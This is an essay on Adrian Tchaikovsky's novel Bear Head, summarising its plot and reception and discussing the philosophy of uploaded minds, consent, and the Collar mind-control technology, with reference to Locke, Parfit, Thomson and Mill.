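# Adrian Tchaikovsky's Bear Head: an uplifted mind in a human brain

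## The novel, its world and its story

*Bear Head* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Adrian Tchaikovsky. Head of Zeus published it in Britain in January 2021, on the 7th according to GeekDad. SFcrowsnest's *Bear Head by Adrian Tchaikovsky (book review)* lists the first edition as a 400-page hardback. It is the second book in a series, between *Dogs of War* (2017) and *Bee Speaker* (2025). In the novel, a construction worker on Mars makes extra money by carrying illegal data in storage implanted in his head. He discovers that his latest cargo is the mind of Honey, a bear from Earth who is an academic and civil rights campaigner. Her recent past involves Warner S. Thompson, a politician on Earth who wants to fit engineered animals like her with technology that forces them to obey.

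Tchaikovsky was born in Lincolnshire in 1972, studied zoology and psychology at Reading, and worked as a legal executive until he took up writing full time in late 2018, according to Locus' *Adrian Tchaikovsky*. He is best known for *Children of Time* (2015), an Arthur C. Clarke Award-winning novel about a civilisation of intelligent spiders. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Adrian Tchaikovsky* (2021), he played down the influence of his degree and gave more credit to the law, which he called an "under-the-hood" part of society that fiction in his genre tends to neglect.

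### Dogs of War

The first novel, *Dogs of War*, is about animals built as soldiers. In its near future, armies have already tried robots and drones, and the disastrous results have opened a market for Bioforms, animals engineered for strength, speech and an intelligence near or above the human level. Science fiction has an older word, uplift, for raising an animal to human-like intelligence. Rex, who narrates much of the book, is a dog almost eight feet tall with a gun on each shoulder, according to Publishers Weekly. He leads a squad belonging to a corporation called Redmark in the Mexican state of Campeche. An implanted chip keeps him obedient, though he hardly needs it, because he most wants his master to call him a Good Dog.

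Honey belongs to Rex's squad, along with Dragon, a giant lizard, and Bees, a swarm with a single mind. She is cleverer than her makers intended and takes a cooler view of people than Rex does. In *Talking Dogs*, a published conversation with the researcher Lucy Nield (Nield, 2022), Tchaikovsky said that the Honey of the first book sees humanity as an environment she has to survive in, and possibly as a tool. Dragon dislikes people, while Rex still feels drawn to them even after he learns how they have used him. The squad's master eventually stands trial for war crimes, the animals have to manage without orders, and by the end of the book Bioforms are on their way to gaining legal rights.

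*Bear Head* is set some time after those rights were established, when they are beginning to erode. Reviewers disagree about how much time has passed. One reader review on NetGalley's *Bear Head* page puts the gap at twenty years, while a journal review, *Adrian Tchaikovsky, Bear Head*, puts it at forty. Lynn's Books' *Bear Head (Dogs of War #2) by Adrian Tchaikovsky* (2021) says only "a few years", which is hard to reconcile with Honey's old age and the half-built city on Mars. Track of Words' *Bear Head* says a few decades, which is probably the safest figure. Newcomers can start with the second book, since GeekDad's reviewer had not read the first and found *Bear Head* almost entirely clear without it.

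### How the book arose

Tchaikovsky had not planned a sequel. He had toyed with a few ideas, but none had stuck. Then, during a convention, about two thirds of the plot came to him in a dream, as he recalled in Runalong the Shelves' *Interviewing Adrian Tchaikovsky*. He wrote it down and started on the book once he had worked out what was missing. Nothing like this had happened to him before, or has since. He told Nield that the dream supplied "the whole business of Mars" and the situation around Thompson, and that he had to rearrange some of the pieces before they made sense.

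The series has a more conventional source in H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), which Tchaikovsky calls the "root text" of *Dogs of War*. In Wells's novel, a scientist on a remote island uses surgery to make animals roughly human and rules them through a code of law that they recite. Tchaikovsky acknowledges the influence with a pun, a company called Morrow Incorporated, and he keeps Wells's central relationship, in which the maker of a thinking creature also expects to be its master.

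Tchaikovsky talked to other people about colonisation, above all the novelist Simon Morden, to develop the Martian setting. He found almost no research on engineering humans to live on Mars, so he drew on zoology and gave his workers features that could plausibly come from other animals, such as extra eyelids, internal dust filters and antifreeze in the blood. He sums up the idea as changing people to fit Mars rather than the other way round.

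Tchaikovsky told Nield that every major human character in the two books has the name of an animal, sometimes well hidden. A lawyer is called Aslan, after the lion in C. S. Lewis, and the surname Murray is a play on the moray eel. Carole Springer, Thompson's assistant, is presumably named after the spaniel. The hero is Jimmy Marten, after a relative of the weasel, but the publisher's description, which Apple Books' *Bear Head* reproduces, spells his surname Martin, and several reviewers follow it. When Nield suggested a play on "Martian", Tchaikovsky said he would love to take the credit but that it was an accident.

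### Bioforms, headspace and Collars

By the time of *Bear Head*, Bioforms have jobs and a public life on Earth. They include dogs, bears, lizards and members of the weasel family. The term now also covers altered humans. The publisher's description calls Jimmy a bioform "engineered out of human stock", and Tchaikovsky sometimes uses the narrower term humaniform for people like him. Not every engineered animal has Honey's mind or her freedom. Tchaikovsky told Nield about a class of security bears that are "just leashed animals with a control chip".

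Headspace is the digital storage in a Mars worker's skull. Jimmy has a surprising amount of it, most of it idle, and he can sell that space on the black market to smugglers who need somewhere to keep data they cannot leave on an official system. The data may be inert, as Jimmy's earlier cargoes were, or it may be an upload, which is a mind recorded as data that can run on hardware other than the brain it came from.

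A Collar is technology that makes its wearer obey. It developed from the chips that controlled the soldiers in the first book. The main political dispute in the second book is over Collaring, the policy of fitting Collars. Supporters present the policy as protection against dangerous animals. Honey is among its best-known opponents.

A Distributed Intelligence is one mind spread across many linked bodies. In Bees, each body is an insect, and the mind consists of the communication between them. HumOS, another survivor from *Dogs of War*, works in a similar way with human bodies. Such a mind can survive the loss of some bodies, or divide and live in two places. Bees has divided, and Swardstrom (2025), in *Bee Speaker (Dogs of War #3) by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, notes that by *Bear Head* there is one Bees on Mars and another on Earth. Governments on Earth regard both Bees and HumOS as terrorists.

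### Hell City

Most of the Martian action takes place in Hellas Planitia, an enormous impact crater. The workers call the settlement there Hell City. A silk canopy over the crater holds in the air that the colony makes, which is gradually becoming thick enough to breathe. The workers' modifications let them spend limited periods outside without a suit. Bees laid the settlement's foundations before the builders came, and people in the city now speak of Bees as a kind of bogeyman out in the desert.

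The workers are building Hell City for the richest people on Earth and will not enjoy it themselves. Its luxury suites stand finished and empty while the workers sleep underground in single-room pods, beside machinery that is slowly failing. In an early publisher's blurb, printed by Uptown Oracle, Jimmy remembers recruitment videos in which men without suits watched robots, bees and Bioforms do all the work. The pay was also supposed to be good, but he is in debt, and the company has altered his body far more than he understood he was agreeing to. Uptown Oracle points out that human experimentation is illegal on Earth, yet every worker on the site is a product of it.

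Hell City has the feel of a frontier town in a western. The sheriff is Rufus, an engineered dog with a tin star, and the bureaucracy is known simply as Admin. Sugar, a self-styled gangster, goes about with two modified bears. Boredom is general, and the local remedy is an expensive drug called Stringer. (The name is one letter away from Carole Springer's, and Track of Words mixes the two up.)

### Three narrators

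Tchaikovsky rotates between three points of view. Jimmy narrates in the first person, and his chapters are the funny ones. He is an addict who complains constantly and tends to pick the worst option available, but he observes himself and the people around him closely. Honey is educated and calm, and she treats nearly everyone with courtesy. She arrives on Mars with her memory in fragments, so her chapters move the story forward while she pieces together what happened to her.

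Carole Springer is personal assistant to Thompson, a World Senate candidate whom most reviewers read as a portrait of Donald Trump. The reader sees Thompson mainly through Springer, who wears a Collar that keeps her devoted to him. Uptown Oracle found her chapters slower than the others but informative about how people on Earth see Bioforms. They are also by far the grimmest part of the book, with scenes that amount to sexual assault.

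Telling the story through Jimmy, Honey and Carole keeps Thompson's thoughts hidden while showing at close quarters what he does to someone. Each narrator also faces a different part of the same problem. Jimmy has sold the use of part of himself, Honey has lost her body, and Carole has lost the ability to refuse. Their three strands start at slightly different times and converge as the novel goes on, so for a while the reader knows that Honey has ended up on Mars but not why.

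### The plot

Jimmy needs money for Stringer, so he accepts when Sugar offers to pay him to store data in his head, as he has done before. Once loaded, the data starts talking to him and says it is Honey, a bear who is a distinguished academic, author and activist. Jimmy wants her gone, but she cannot easily leave, and he soon finds that she can sometimes move his body.

Honey's recovered memories reveal what happened on Earth. She had become a celebrity, often invited to conferences and public functions, and for a time her life seemed good. But organisers wanted her to speak about Bioform rights and seldom about anything else she knew, according to Runalong the Shelves' *Bear Head by Adrian Tchaikovsky*. Lynn's Books compares her to a performing bear, there to show the public how well a Bioform can behave. When she said what she really thought, she attracted the attention of dangerous people.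 Meanwhile, the public was turning against Bioforms. People who feared for their jobs were ready to blame them, and Thompson was willing to encourage this. Some Bioforms had even given up their freedom voluntarily. Honey lost her body in the crisis that followed, and her mind was transmitted to Mars.

Carole's chapters follow Thompson's campaign from inside his office. She arranges his life, carries out his orders and is nearby during his regular meetings with a doctor about controlling minds. Thompson has extended Collaring from animals to people, and Carole is an early proof that it works on them. She struggles with questions of right and wrong, but the Collar does not let her act on them.

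On Mars, Honey has remembered enough to know that she must find Bees, her old comrade from the squad, who is hiding in the airless desert after an attempt on Earth to destroy it with a virus. Bees is the unknown and possibly lethal intelligence mentioned in the publisher's description. To reach Bees, Honey needs Jimmy's legs, voice and local knowledge, but by now creditors, Rufus and Admin are all looking for him. The two bicker, make mistakes at each other's expense and slowly come to trust each other, and Jimmy's craving for the drug gives way to some sense of what Mars means to him.

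Contact with Bees joins the two halves of the novel. Honey's errand turns out to be directly connected to Thompson's plan for a lasting hold on power, which also involves Jimmy and the Bioforms of Hell City on Mars. The Bioforms must decide whom to help. In the last act, Thompson's opponents defeat the plan. Mars nearly collapses in the process, but Bees and Honey save it, and the settlement later becomes a communal society.

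NetGalley reviewers disagreed about this ending. One, who liked the scenes between Jimmy and Honey, found the final revelations and the climax unconvincing and suspected Tchaikovsky had hurried the book out while its politics were current. Another found the ending effective and hopeful, with some intriguing ideas left open for a sequel.

The sequel, *Bee Speaker*, is set some two hundred years later (Jelic, 2026, *Review of Bee Speaker*). Civilisation on Earth has collapsed after a long series of droughts, floods and regional wars. Martian society has survived because its engineered people and animals, helped by Bees, had to cooperate. When a plea for help arrives from Earth, two humaniforms, a dog and a dragon set out to answer it. They run into trouble at once, partly because the Martians have forgotten how treacherous humans can be.

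## Two minds in one body

Jimmy and Honey share a skull for most of *Bear Head*. This raises the questions of whether the mind that wakes on Mars is really the bear who lost her body on Earth, and what she has a right to do with Jimmy's body, since he never agreed to have her there.

### How Honey reaches Jimmy

Honey lost her body in the crisis that followed her clash with Thompson, and only her mind reached Mars. GeekDad's reviewer describes her from then on as a digital consciousness, so she apparently has no body on Earth to return to. The reviewer at Runalong the Shelves writes that Honey "got herself into Jimmy's head" and warns that these scenes are hard to read because Honey is such good company. "Got herself" suggests that she had some part in her own escape, though if so, she does not know it when she wakes.

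On Mars, the data goes into the storage Jimmy has offered Sugar. *Books* (2023), a page of reviews on the University of York's website, says Jimmy has loaded "the wrong data", which would make Honey's arrival an accident on his part. The publisher's description suggests the arrival was planned, since it has Honey on Mars to make contact with the intelligence in the desert. Both could be true if someone meant Honey to reach Mars without Jimmy knowing what he was carrying.

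Unlike his earlier, inert cargoes, this one can think and talk to him. Honey can say who she is, but not how she got there. The Track of Words reviewer finds her a bit confused about what she is doing, though she knows she wants to reach Bees. The worst gap in her memory therefore seems to be recent, covering Thompson and the loss of her body.

Jimmy then finds that Honey can do more than talk. A reviewer on NetGalley notes that she shares his head all the time but the rest of his body only now and then. Even when Jimmy controls his own limbs, he may be speaking for her. Mark Yon, who reviewed the novel for SFFWorld (2021), calls him "the articulate body through which Honey's ideas are communicated". The reviewer at At Boundary's Edge (2021) says that both of them narrate in the first person, while the chapters set on Earth are in the third, and found the switches jarring, though that arguably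 suits the situation.

### Whether the upload is Honey

In the publisher's description, the data "claims" to be a distinguished academic and also "claims to be a bear". Jimmy has no obvious way to check. An impostor with access to Honey's memories would presumably make the same claims in the same voice, so her word alone cannot prove who she is.

The argument for believing her is that continuity of memory and character makes someone the same person over time, and that the upload has enough of both.

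The first premise goes back to John Locke. In the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), Locke argued that a person goes wherever their consciousness goes. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with all the prince's memories, Locke thought the result would be the same person as the prince, even if the neighbours took him for the cobbler. He also imagined two consciousnesses that share a body but never communicate, one running it by day and the other by night, and thought them as distinct as Socrates and Plato. Jimmy and Honey communicate constantly, but each has a separate past and aims, and that is enough to make them two people on Locke's account.

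Some philosophers, called animalists, reject the premise because they hold that each of us is a living organism. They would say that Honey was a bear, that she ended when the bear did, and that what reached Mars is an extremely good record of her. Remy Sharp, who reviewed the novel on a personal blog in 2026, reads it as being about whether a person can be entirely digital, and an animalist has to answer no. That position is coherent, but it is hard to hold on to through whole chapters in which Honey says "I". Tchaikovsky's choice of narrator proves nothing about personal identity, but it does show that the book favours the view that a digital Honey is a person.

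Honey's damaged memory causes trouble for the second premise. Locke tied identity to what a person can remember, which seems to imply that the Honey on Mars is not the bear who crossed Thompson until she remembers doing so. Thomas Reid found the flaw in this rule in 1785. In his example, an old general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the young officer remembered being beaten as a boy, but the general has forgotten the beating. By Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy.

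Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) avoids the contradiction by counting overlapping chains of connections, which include memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. Two stages of a life belong together if enough of these connections link each day to the next, even when few connect the two stages directly.

Honey's psychological continuity is weak at exactly the point where she changed hardware, but it is probably not completely broken. She knows her name, her profession and her old comrade, and she has kept her manners. People who wake from a head injury with no memory of the accident are in much the same position, and others still regard them as the same people.

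A less comfortable description is that the upload learns about Honey as someone might learn about another person from their diaries. A StoryGraph reviewer, strategineer, enjoyed watching the upload come to life gradually as it unravels Honey's memories and learns "who she was and who she is now". Remembering differs from reading diaries if the memories come back from the inside, as things she did and felt, and connect with what she already wants. Honey's memories seem to come back this way, since she tells them in her own voice. If she were only reading a stranger's records, the second premise would fail.

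Copying is a separate worry, and Parfit's best-known example involves the same journey. A machine on Earth scans a traveller, destroys the body and radios the information to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact replica. Many people would accept this as a way to travel. In Parfit's other version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, able to talk to the replica on Mars. The replica cannot simply be the traveller, because there are now two of them, yet it is no different from the replica in the first version.

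Honey faces the same problem. Sending a file normally leaves the original where it was, and whoever sent her could in principle have sent her twice. The loss of her body probably removes the obvious rival, but it would be strange if who is on Mars depended on whether somebody had emptied a drive on Earth. Parfit concluded that psychological connections matter in survival, rather than identity, and one person can have those connections with two successors. In the novel, Bees already lives like this, divided between the planets and going by the same name on both.

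Unlike Parfit's traveller, who gets a new body exactly like the old one, Honey gets Jimmy's. She has lost a bear's size, strength and sense of smell, and if character depends partly on the body, she has presumably lost some of hers too. Still, the mind in Jimmy's head has a good claim to be Honey as long as there is only one of her. If there were two, each would have nearly everything that made Honey worth saving.

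Whether the other mind in his head is an impostor makes little difference for Jimmy. An impostor who could think and want things would also be a person, so he would still be sharing his head with someone else.

### What Jimmy agreed to

Jimmy had lost some control over his body before Honey arrived. Uptown Oracle's reviewer argues that the company stretched his consent to be altered for Mars, upgrading him "vastly more than he can comprehend" until he was arguably no longer human. The reviewer for At Boundary's Edge mentions iguana DNA and calls Jimmy's half of the book its best idea, because it reverses the first novel by making people more like animals.

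Uptown Oracle makes two complaints that need different remedies. If the company did more to Jimmy than he had agreed to, it could have avoided the fault by keeping to the terms. If he did not understand what he was agreeing to, keeping to the terms would not have been enough. This second fault is also harder to fix, because an honest recruiter could have listed the changes but could hardly have conveyed what it is like to live with them. The recruitment videos Jimmy remembers suggest that nobody tried. In his interview with Runalong the Shelves, Tchaikovsky spoke of people "being gifted with" these features, but it is not obvious how a worker would give them up on leaving the job.

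Headspace is one of these alterations. GeekDad's reviewer says that Jimmy has "illegally sublet" it. The word fits because that part of his head belongs to somebody else, and Jimmy is in effect its tenant.

Jimmy's deal with Sugar was for storage. His debts and addiction make her offer look predatory, but they do not by themselves invalidate his consent. People in debt often make binding agreements, and a rule that disregarded their consent would take away one of the few things Jimmy has to sell. His complaint about Honey does not depend on this question anyway. Even if he agreed freely, he agreed to hold the kind of data he had held before, none of which had ever spoken to him. If a man willingly takes money to keep a trunk in his spare room and then finds someone living in it, he has not agreed to a lodger.

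One NetGalley reviewer blames Jimmy's "own foolishness and desperation" for his situation, which is partly fair. A smuggler who asks no questions accepts that the cargo may be worse than he has been told, and Jimmy could have foreseen trouble with the law or with whoever owned the data. But another mind moving into his head is a different kind of risk, and his earlier jobs had given him no reason to expect it.

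Uptown Oracle's reviewer calls Honey's presence "a violation itself", apart from her power to take over his body. That seems right, but it leaves open who is to blame, because Honey also woke up to find herself in his head. Locke held people responsible only for what they can be conscious of having done. If Honey planned her own escape and then forgot it, his theory would awkwardly make her blameless at first and guilty later, as the memory came back. It is more natural to say that she was responsible all along and may have had a good excuse.

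### Thomson's violinist

"A Defense of Abortion" (1971), by Judith Jarvis Thomson, opens with what is probably the closest well-known case in philosophy. You wake up in bed, back to back with an unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney ailment and only you have the right blood type, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into yours. If you unplug him now he will die, but in nine months he will have recovered. Thomson expects readers to agree that it would be kind to stay but that nobody can demand it. She argues that this is because a right to life does not include a right to use another person's body, even if one needs it to live.

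Much of this fits Honey. She needs a place in Jimmy's head in particular, he did not agree to host her, and she cannot easily leave. If he can only get her out by letting her die, he faces the choice Thomson describes, and by Thomson's reasoning he may refuse to keep hosting her.

Thomson adds that you may unplug yourself from the violinist, but if he somehow survives, you may not then cut his throat. Your right to have your body back does not include a right to his death. This limit matters more for an upload, which can be moved, than for a human patient who has nowhere else to go. If Jimmy could safely transfer Honey to other storage, he would have the right to insist on it, but not to delete her instead. He probably also ought to put up with her while they look for somewhere to move her. Thomson thought that if the violinist needed only an hour, refusing him would be indecent, though it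 would still not violate his rights.

The cases differ first in how the connection came about. The Society of Music Lovers kidnaps its victim, whereas Jimmy rented out space in his head. Critics of Thomson often make a similar point, that someone who knowingly risks creating a dependent person owes that person more than a kidnap victim would. Thomson anticipated this objection, arguing that if you open a window to air a stuffy room, neither a burglar who climbs in nor an innocent person who blunders in gains a right to stay. Honey is more like the innocent person. Jimmy's position is a little weaker than the householder's, since he acted for money and knew that it was illegal, but his carelessness seems at most to oblige him to help her find another home.

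The larger difference is that the violinist only uses your kidneys, whereas Honey can sometimes move Jimmy's body and has her own plans for where it should go. A reader who thinks Thomson is wrong, and that the kidnapped person must stay in bed for nine months, could argue that Honey may stay stored in Jimmy's head because that keeps her alive. Using his legs needs a separate justification. An emergency might provide one, if Jimmy were about to get them both killed. Her better education and more important errand do not, and Honey in particular should distrust that kind of argument, because she spent years opposing people who would control Bioforms for the general good.

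Jimmy also has to do more than keep her alive, because her errand to Bees requires him to take risks on her behalf. She has no set date to leave, either. Thomson's case gets stronger as the stay gets longer, and she asks what her opponents would say if it lasted nine years, or the rest of your life.

Honey's power is limited, because she has no body of her own and depends on a man who wants her gone and has a long record of bad decisions. Uptown Oracle's reviewer points out that she loses her freedom again while still fighting for it.

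### From quarrelling to cooperation

Reviewers disagree about how far the pair's early bickering gives way to trust. One NetGalley reviewer says that an "embittered, barely educated addict" and a high-profile academic soon realise they must cooperate to survive, and liked the way they make amends for their mistakes. Yon found the reluctant partnership rather predictable but well done, and thought the two understood each other by the end. Uptown Oracle's reviewer thought they did not even seem to like each other.

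That disagreement affects whether Jimmy's cooperation counts as agreement. If he goes along with Honey only because they will both die otherwise, he is making the best of a situation he cannot leave, as a hostage might. If he has come to care about what she is doing, and would help her even if she could leave his brain, he has agreed. Over the course of the novel, he seems to move some way from the first position towards the second.

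A sceptic could distrust Jimmy's change of heart because Honey is living in his head. The worry is serious, since his approval would count for nothing if her intrusion had produced it, and the book also shows Carole, whose devotion to Thompson comes from the Collar. But Honey seems to win Jimmy over in the ordinary way, by talking to him and treating him decently. He argues back throughout and can see what she is asking of him.

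So his later agreement can be real, but it only gives Honey permission to stay from then on, and perhaps to borrow an arm when she asks. It does not mean he allowed her arrival. He can forgive it or decide not to hold it against her, but either would make sense only if there was something to forgive.

Only necessity could excuse Honey's entry into Jimmy's head. The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Feinberg thought the hiker was justified in breaking in but still owed the owner compensation. Honey's case is similar if Jimmy's head was her only refuge, although Jimmy, unlike the cabin's owner, was present. She would owe him a good deal, and his coming to like her would not cancel the debt unless he chose to forgive it.

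## Collaring and Thompson's plan

Jimmy can argue with the mind in his head, and it sometimes listens, but Carole Springer's Collar compels her to act even when she has doubts.

### What a Collar does

A Collar is an implant that makes its wearer carry out the instructions of whoever controls it. It can stop people from acting and can also make them do things they would otherwise refuse, so one NetGalley reviewer's term, "implanted inhibitors", covers only the first of these. Carole still has a conscience, so another reviewer on the site slightly overstates the effect in saying that Collaring eradicates free will.

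Threats, persuasion and training also produce obedience, but not in the way a Collar does. A threat makes the consequences of refusing worse, but someone with a gun to their head can still refuse. Persuasion offers reasons, good or bad, which the listener can reject. Training comes closer to a Collar because it changes what an animal wants. In *Dogs of War*, Rex has both a control chip and a trained need to please his master. Tchaikovsky told Nield that Rex has to keep breaking free after throwing off the hardware, because his master's approval is still part of how he thinks. Training can therefore outlast a chip, but Rex can work against it by learning more about what he has done and for whom. A working Collar makes its wearer obey no matter what they learn.

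The Collar affects thought as well as movement. Remy Sharp describes people who are forced to act against their will and also to think in certain ways, "submissive by design". Yet SFcrowsnest's reviewer notes that Carole keeps her scruples alongside her devotion.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar state of mind in 1971. His unwilling addict craves a drug, wishes he did not, and always takes it because the craving is stronger than the wish. Carole is like this addict, except that someone else chose her craving. A more thorough Collar would remove her doubts too, which would make it more comfortable to wear but arguably worse, because no part of her would still object.

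### The case for Collaring Bioforms

Supporters defend Collaring on grounds of safety, a word that Uptown Oracle's reviewer puts in quotation marks. Roughly, they argue that Bioforms are dangerous, that people living alongside them need some assurance, and that a Collar provides it with little downside because it only prevents harm.

Bioforms can be dangerous. The publisher's description of *Dogs of War*, which *Books* reprints, says Rex is bulletproof and has a voice designed to frighten people. But his squad fought its dirty war while its control chips were working. Tchaikovsky told Nield that such soldiers are convenient because their masters can order them to do something horrible, express shock at what they have done, and have them destroyed. He gave the example of a police dog that tears out a protester's throat on command. The handler considers it a good dog until he needs someone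 to blame, and then it is a bad dog. If Bioforms owe their reputation largely to what they did under orders, the people who gave the orders are a large part of the danger, and a Collar gives such people more power.

The demand for assurance has some justification, because courts mostly act after the event, and one lapse by an animal of Rex's size could kill several people. A frightened public can also turn violent, so a Bioform might be safer with a Collar. In the novel, though, much of the fear is about losing jobs to Bioforms, and Collaring would give people more reason for it. A worker who cannot refuse an order cannot turn down a night shift or hold out for better pay, and many employers would prefer such a worker. A Collar also wouldn't satisfy everyone on Thompson's side, since some of them want more than assurance. Mark Yon says in a review, also on NetGalley, that Thompson's movement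 even aims to get rid of Bioforms, as aberrations and a threat to "normal" people.

A Collar enforces obedience, so the claim that it only prevents harm is false. It prevents harm only when the person in control wants it to. The novel's security bears, which Tchaikovsky calls "Bad News Bears", have control chips, and they are employed because they are dangerous. A device that only blocked violence would be closer to the treatment in Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), which makes a young criminal feel sick at the thought of hurting anyone. Burgess's prison chaplain objects that the patient can no longer choose to be good, and the treatment also leaves him unable to defend himself, but nobody can use it to send him out to attack someone.

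A supporter might still argue that a properly run Collar would do nothing most of the time. Another of Frankfurt's examples, from 1969, seems to help. Black can control Jones's decision, but will do so only if Jones is about to choose something Black dislikes. Jones happens to choose what Black wants, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for his choice even though he could not have done otherwise. By the same reasoning, a peaceful dog with an idle Collar would still be acting for its own reasons.

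That may well be true of the dog's responsibility, but it does not make the dog free. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master can interfere at any time and answers to no one. Such a slave has good reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. The journal review *Adrian Tchaikovsky, Bear Head* treats the novel as a warning about new technology in unscrupulous hands. If Pettit is right, giving the technology to scrupulous people would not solve the problem, though they would be better than Thompson.

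### Honey's warning

Honey herself objects that "Collaring Bioforms today is Collaring everyone tomorrow." She says this to a man named John, in a passage that a NetGalley reviewer quotes. She imagines staying silent when they Collared the dogs, because she was not a dog, and then finding that she could not speak out for herself "because I had a Collar".

Honey is adapting the confession of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who spent years in Nazi camps. Niemöller listed the groups he had failed to speak up for, and ended with his own arrest, when nobody was left to speak for him. In Honey's version, the people who might object are all still there, perhaps in the same jobs and homes, but they can no longer object. An observer might even take their silence for approval.

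Honey's warning is a slippery slope argument, but it avoids a common weakness of such arguments by explaining why anyone would take the next step. Each round of Collaring removes some of the people who would have opposed the next one. The policy would also be hard to reverse, since the people with the best reason to campaign against Collars would be wearing them. If a device can control a mind as good as Honey's, it is not obvious why a human brain should be much harder to control, and Thompson has already done this to Carole.

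One weakness of the warning is that it appeals to human self-interest. A listener sure that Collaring would stop at animals could accept everything Honey says and still vote for it. Honey may have judged this the argument most likely to work on John. But Collaring the dogs would be wrong even if it went no further, provided that the dogs are beings who can be wronged in this way.

### Carole Springer

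Thompson Collars Carole instead of relying on a non-disclosure agreement, according to one NetGalley reviewer. An assistant who has signed an agreement can still go to a journalist and risk being sued, as some do, but Carole can't. She knows a great deal about Thompson, and the Collar lets him keep her close without having to earn her silence.

Uptown Oracle's reviewer compares Carole to a frog in slowly heating water, except that the technology prevents her from jumping out. Her staying therefore can't be treated as a kind of agreement, the way people often treat it when they ask why someone stayed with an abusive employer or partner.

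Thompson also uses Carole's obedience for sex. The novel treats this as abuse, and one NetGalley reviewer's content warning lists both rape and "inability to consent". Carole may comply and even seem eager, because the Collar makes her want to please him. This would be evidence of consent only if she were able to refuse, and Thompson has paid for a device that prevents her from refusing.

Even if Carole had agreed to the Collar when she took the job, that would not excuse Thompson. Consent to sex has to be consent to what is happening at the time, and the person must be able to withdraw it, so no contract signed in advance could replace it. Another NetGalley reviewer describes Carole as a woman "whose right to say no was removed". Strictly, she still has that right but has lost the power to exercise it, which is why Thompson wrongs her every time he orders her to have sex.

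The Collar also affects how much blame Carole deserves for what she does on Thompson's behalf. She helps to run a campaign that would put others in her position, and in public she may look like a willing accomplice. But she cannot refuse his orders, so she seems no more responsible for obeying them than the police dog in Tchaikovsky's example. Unlike the dog, she can tell that some of the orders are wrong, so she has to live with having carried them out as well as with Thompson's treatment of her.

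### The dogs who choose the Collar

Some dogs in *Bear Head* accept the Collar voluntarily, for religious reasons. Their obedience rests on a deep and complex theology, though it looks slavish. Nield observed that they keep obeying even when they dislike their orders, because they have chosen to be loyal. Tchaikovsky told Nield that the dogs' religion "came out of nowhere" while he was writing the chapter in which they explain it to Honey. He knew the conversation had to happen but not where it would go, and he said the result made "so much terrifying sense".

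This makes them harder to dismiss than Rex. Tchaikovsky attributes Rex's naivety to the people who kept information from him, and says the lesson of the first book is that uninformed loyalty is bad. He counts religious faith, patriotism and nationalism among the levers that can make people do harm without examining what they are obeying. These dogs have examined what they are obeying, and they can defend their decision to a distinguished academic who has spent much of her life arguing the other side. They also live at a time when Bioforms have rights to give up.

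A sceptic could reply that the examination was unfair. Tchaikovsky's reading on dog cognition suggested to him that some fifteen thousand years of rapid evolution had adapted dogs to an environment that is "us", and he found it hard to imagine a dog that had cut itself off from people completely. The engineers in his fiction then built on that adaptation. In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), Douglas Adams has a cow-like animal, bred to want to be eaten, come to the table and recommend its own shoulder. Most readers feel its enthusiasm makes the meal worse. But humans did not choose where their desires came from either, and if breeding were enough to invalidate a dog's decision to obey, it might also invalidate a dog's decision to be free.

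John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a way to object to the Collar without deciding whether the dogs' faith is really their own. Mill held that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, never merely for their own good. Although this seems to allow people to Collar themselves, he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery, and thought the law should treat the contract as void.

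Mill held that we respect a man's choices out of respect for his liberty, and because his choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of leaving the choice to him. Mill therefore concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". The argument applies even more strongly to a Collar. An observer can see that the bargain has gone wrong when a slave resents his master, works slowly or runs away, but a dog whose Collar also shaped its feelings might give no such sign.

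Not everyone accepts Mill's exception. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), argued that if people are sovereign over their own lives, they may give up even their future freedom. But he thought the state could refuse to enforce such contracts, because it is hard to be sure that anyone has entered one voluntarily. Feinberg's argument about sovereignty seems a serious challenge to Mill, since ordinary choices such as having a child also close off many later ones.

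A Collar closes off options and also hands all its wearer's later decisions to somebody else. People who regret having a child, by contrast, can still decide what to do about the life they now have. A person can agree to a limited version of this control. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore his pleas until the ship had passed. He knew what he was giving up, why, and roughly for how long. A Collar that blocked one kind of act and released its wearer after a month could be defended in the same way. But a dog that accepts permanent obedience to a master agrees to orders that neither of them has yet thought of, so it can consent to the operation but not, in any useful sense, to everything that follows.

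Religious orders also ask for obedience, sometimes for life, and few people want to ban them. But unlike a Collared dog, a monk who loses his faith can leave. Mill defended the Mormons' right to live by rules he disliked, including polygamy, provided that anyone dissatisfied could leave. The dogs may worship as they please and obey a master all their lives if their faith requires it, but they do not need a Collar to do so. Obedience they could withdraw at any moment might seem better proof of devotion, though they may have a theological answer to that.

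Even Nozick could accept a simpler objection, which is that the dogs' masters may order them to hurt other people, who have not consented to anything. The reviewer in *Books* concludes that "it's immoral to outsource our morality". This applies to humans too, since some people in the novel also deliberately give up their rights.

### What Thompson wants

Thompson publicly campaigns to control animals. According to SFcrowsnest's reviewer, the technology once used to control Bioforms is being adapted in secret experiments for use on human employees, and Thompson privately uses his money and influence to develop it further and strengthen his hold over his followers.

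Thompson wants to stay in power, a fairly ordinary aim for a politician, and Runalong the Shelves' reviewer calls his plan "both egotistically low key and yet horribly brilliant". Politicians normally depend on people who may desert them, such as aides who resign or allies who get a better offer, but Thompson has found a way to avoid this. He does not have to keep his promises to Carole, or even be pleasant to her, and a government staffed by people like her could survive almost any scandal.

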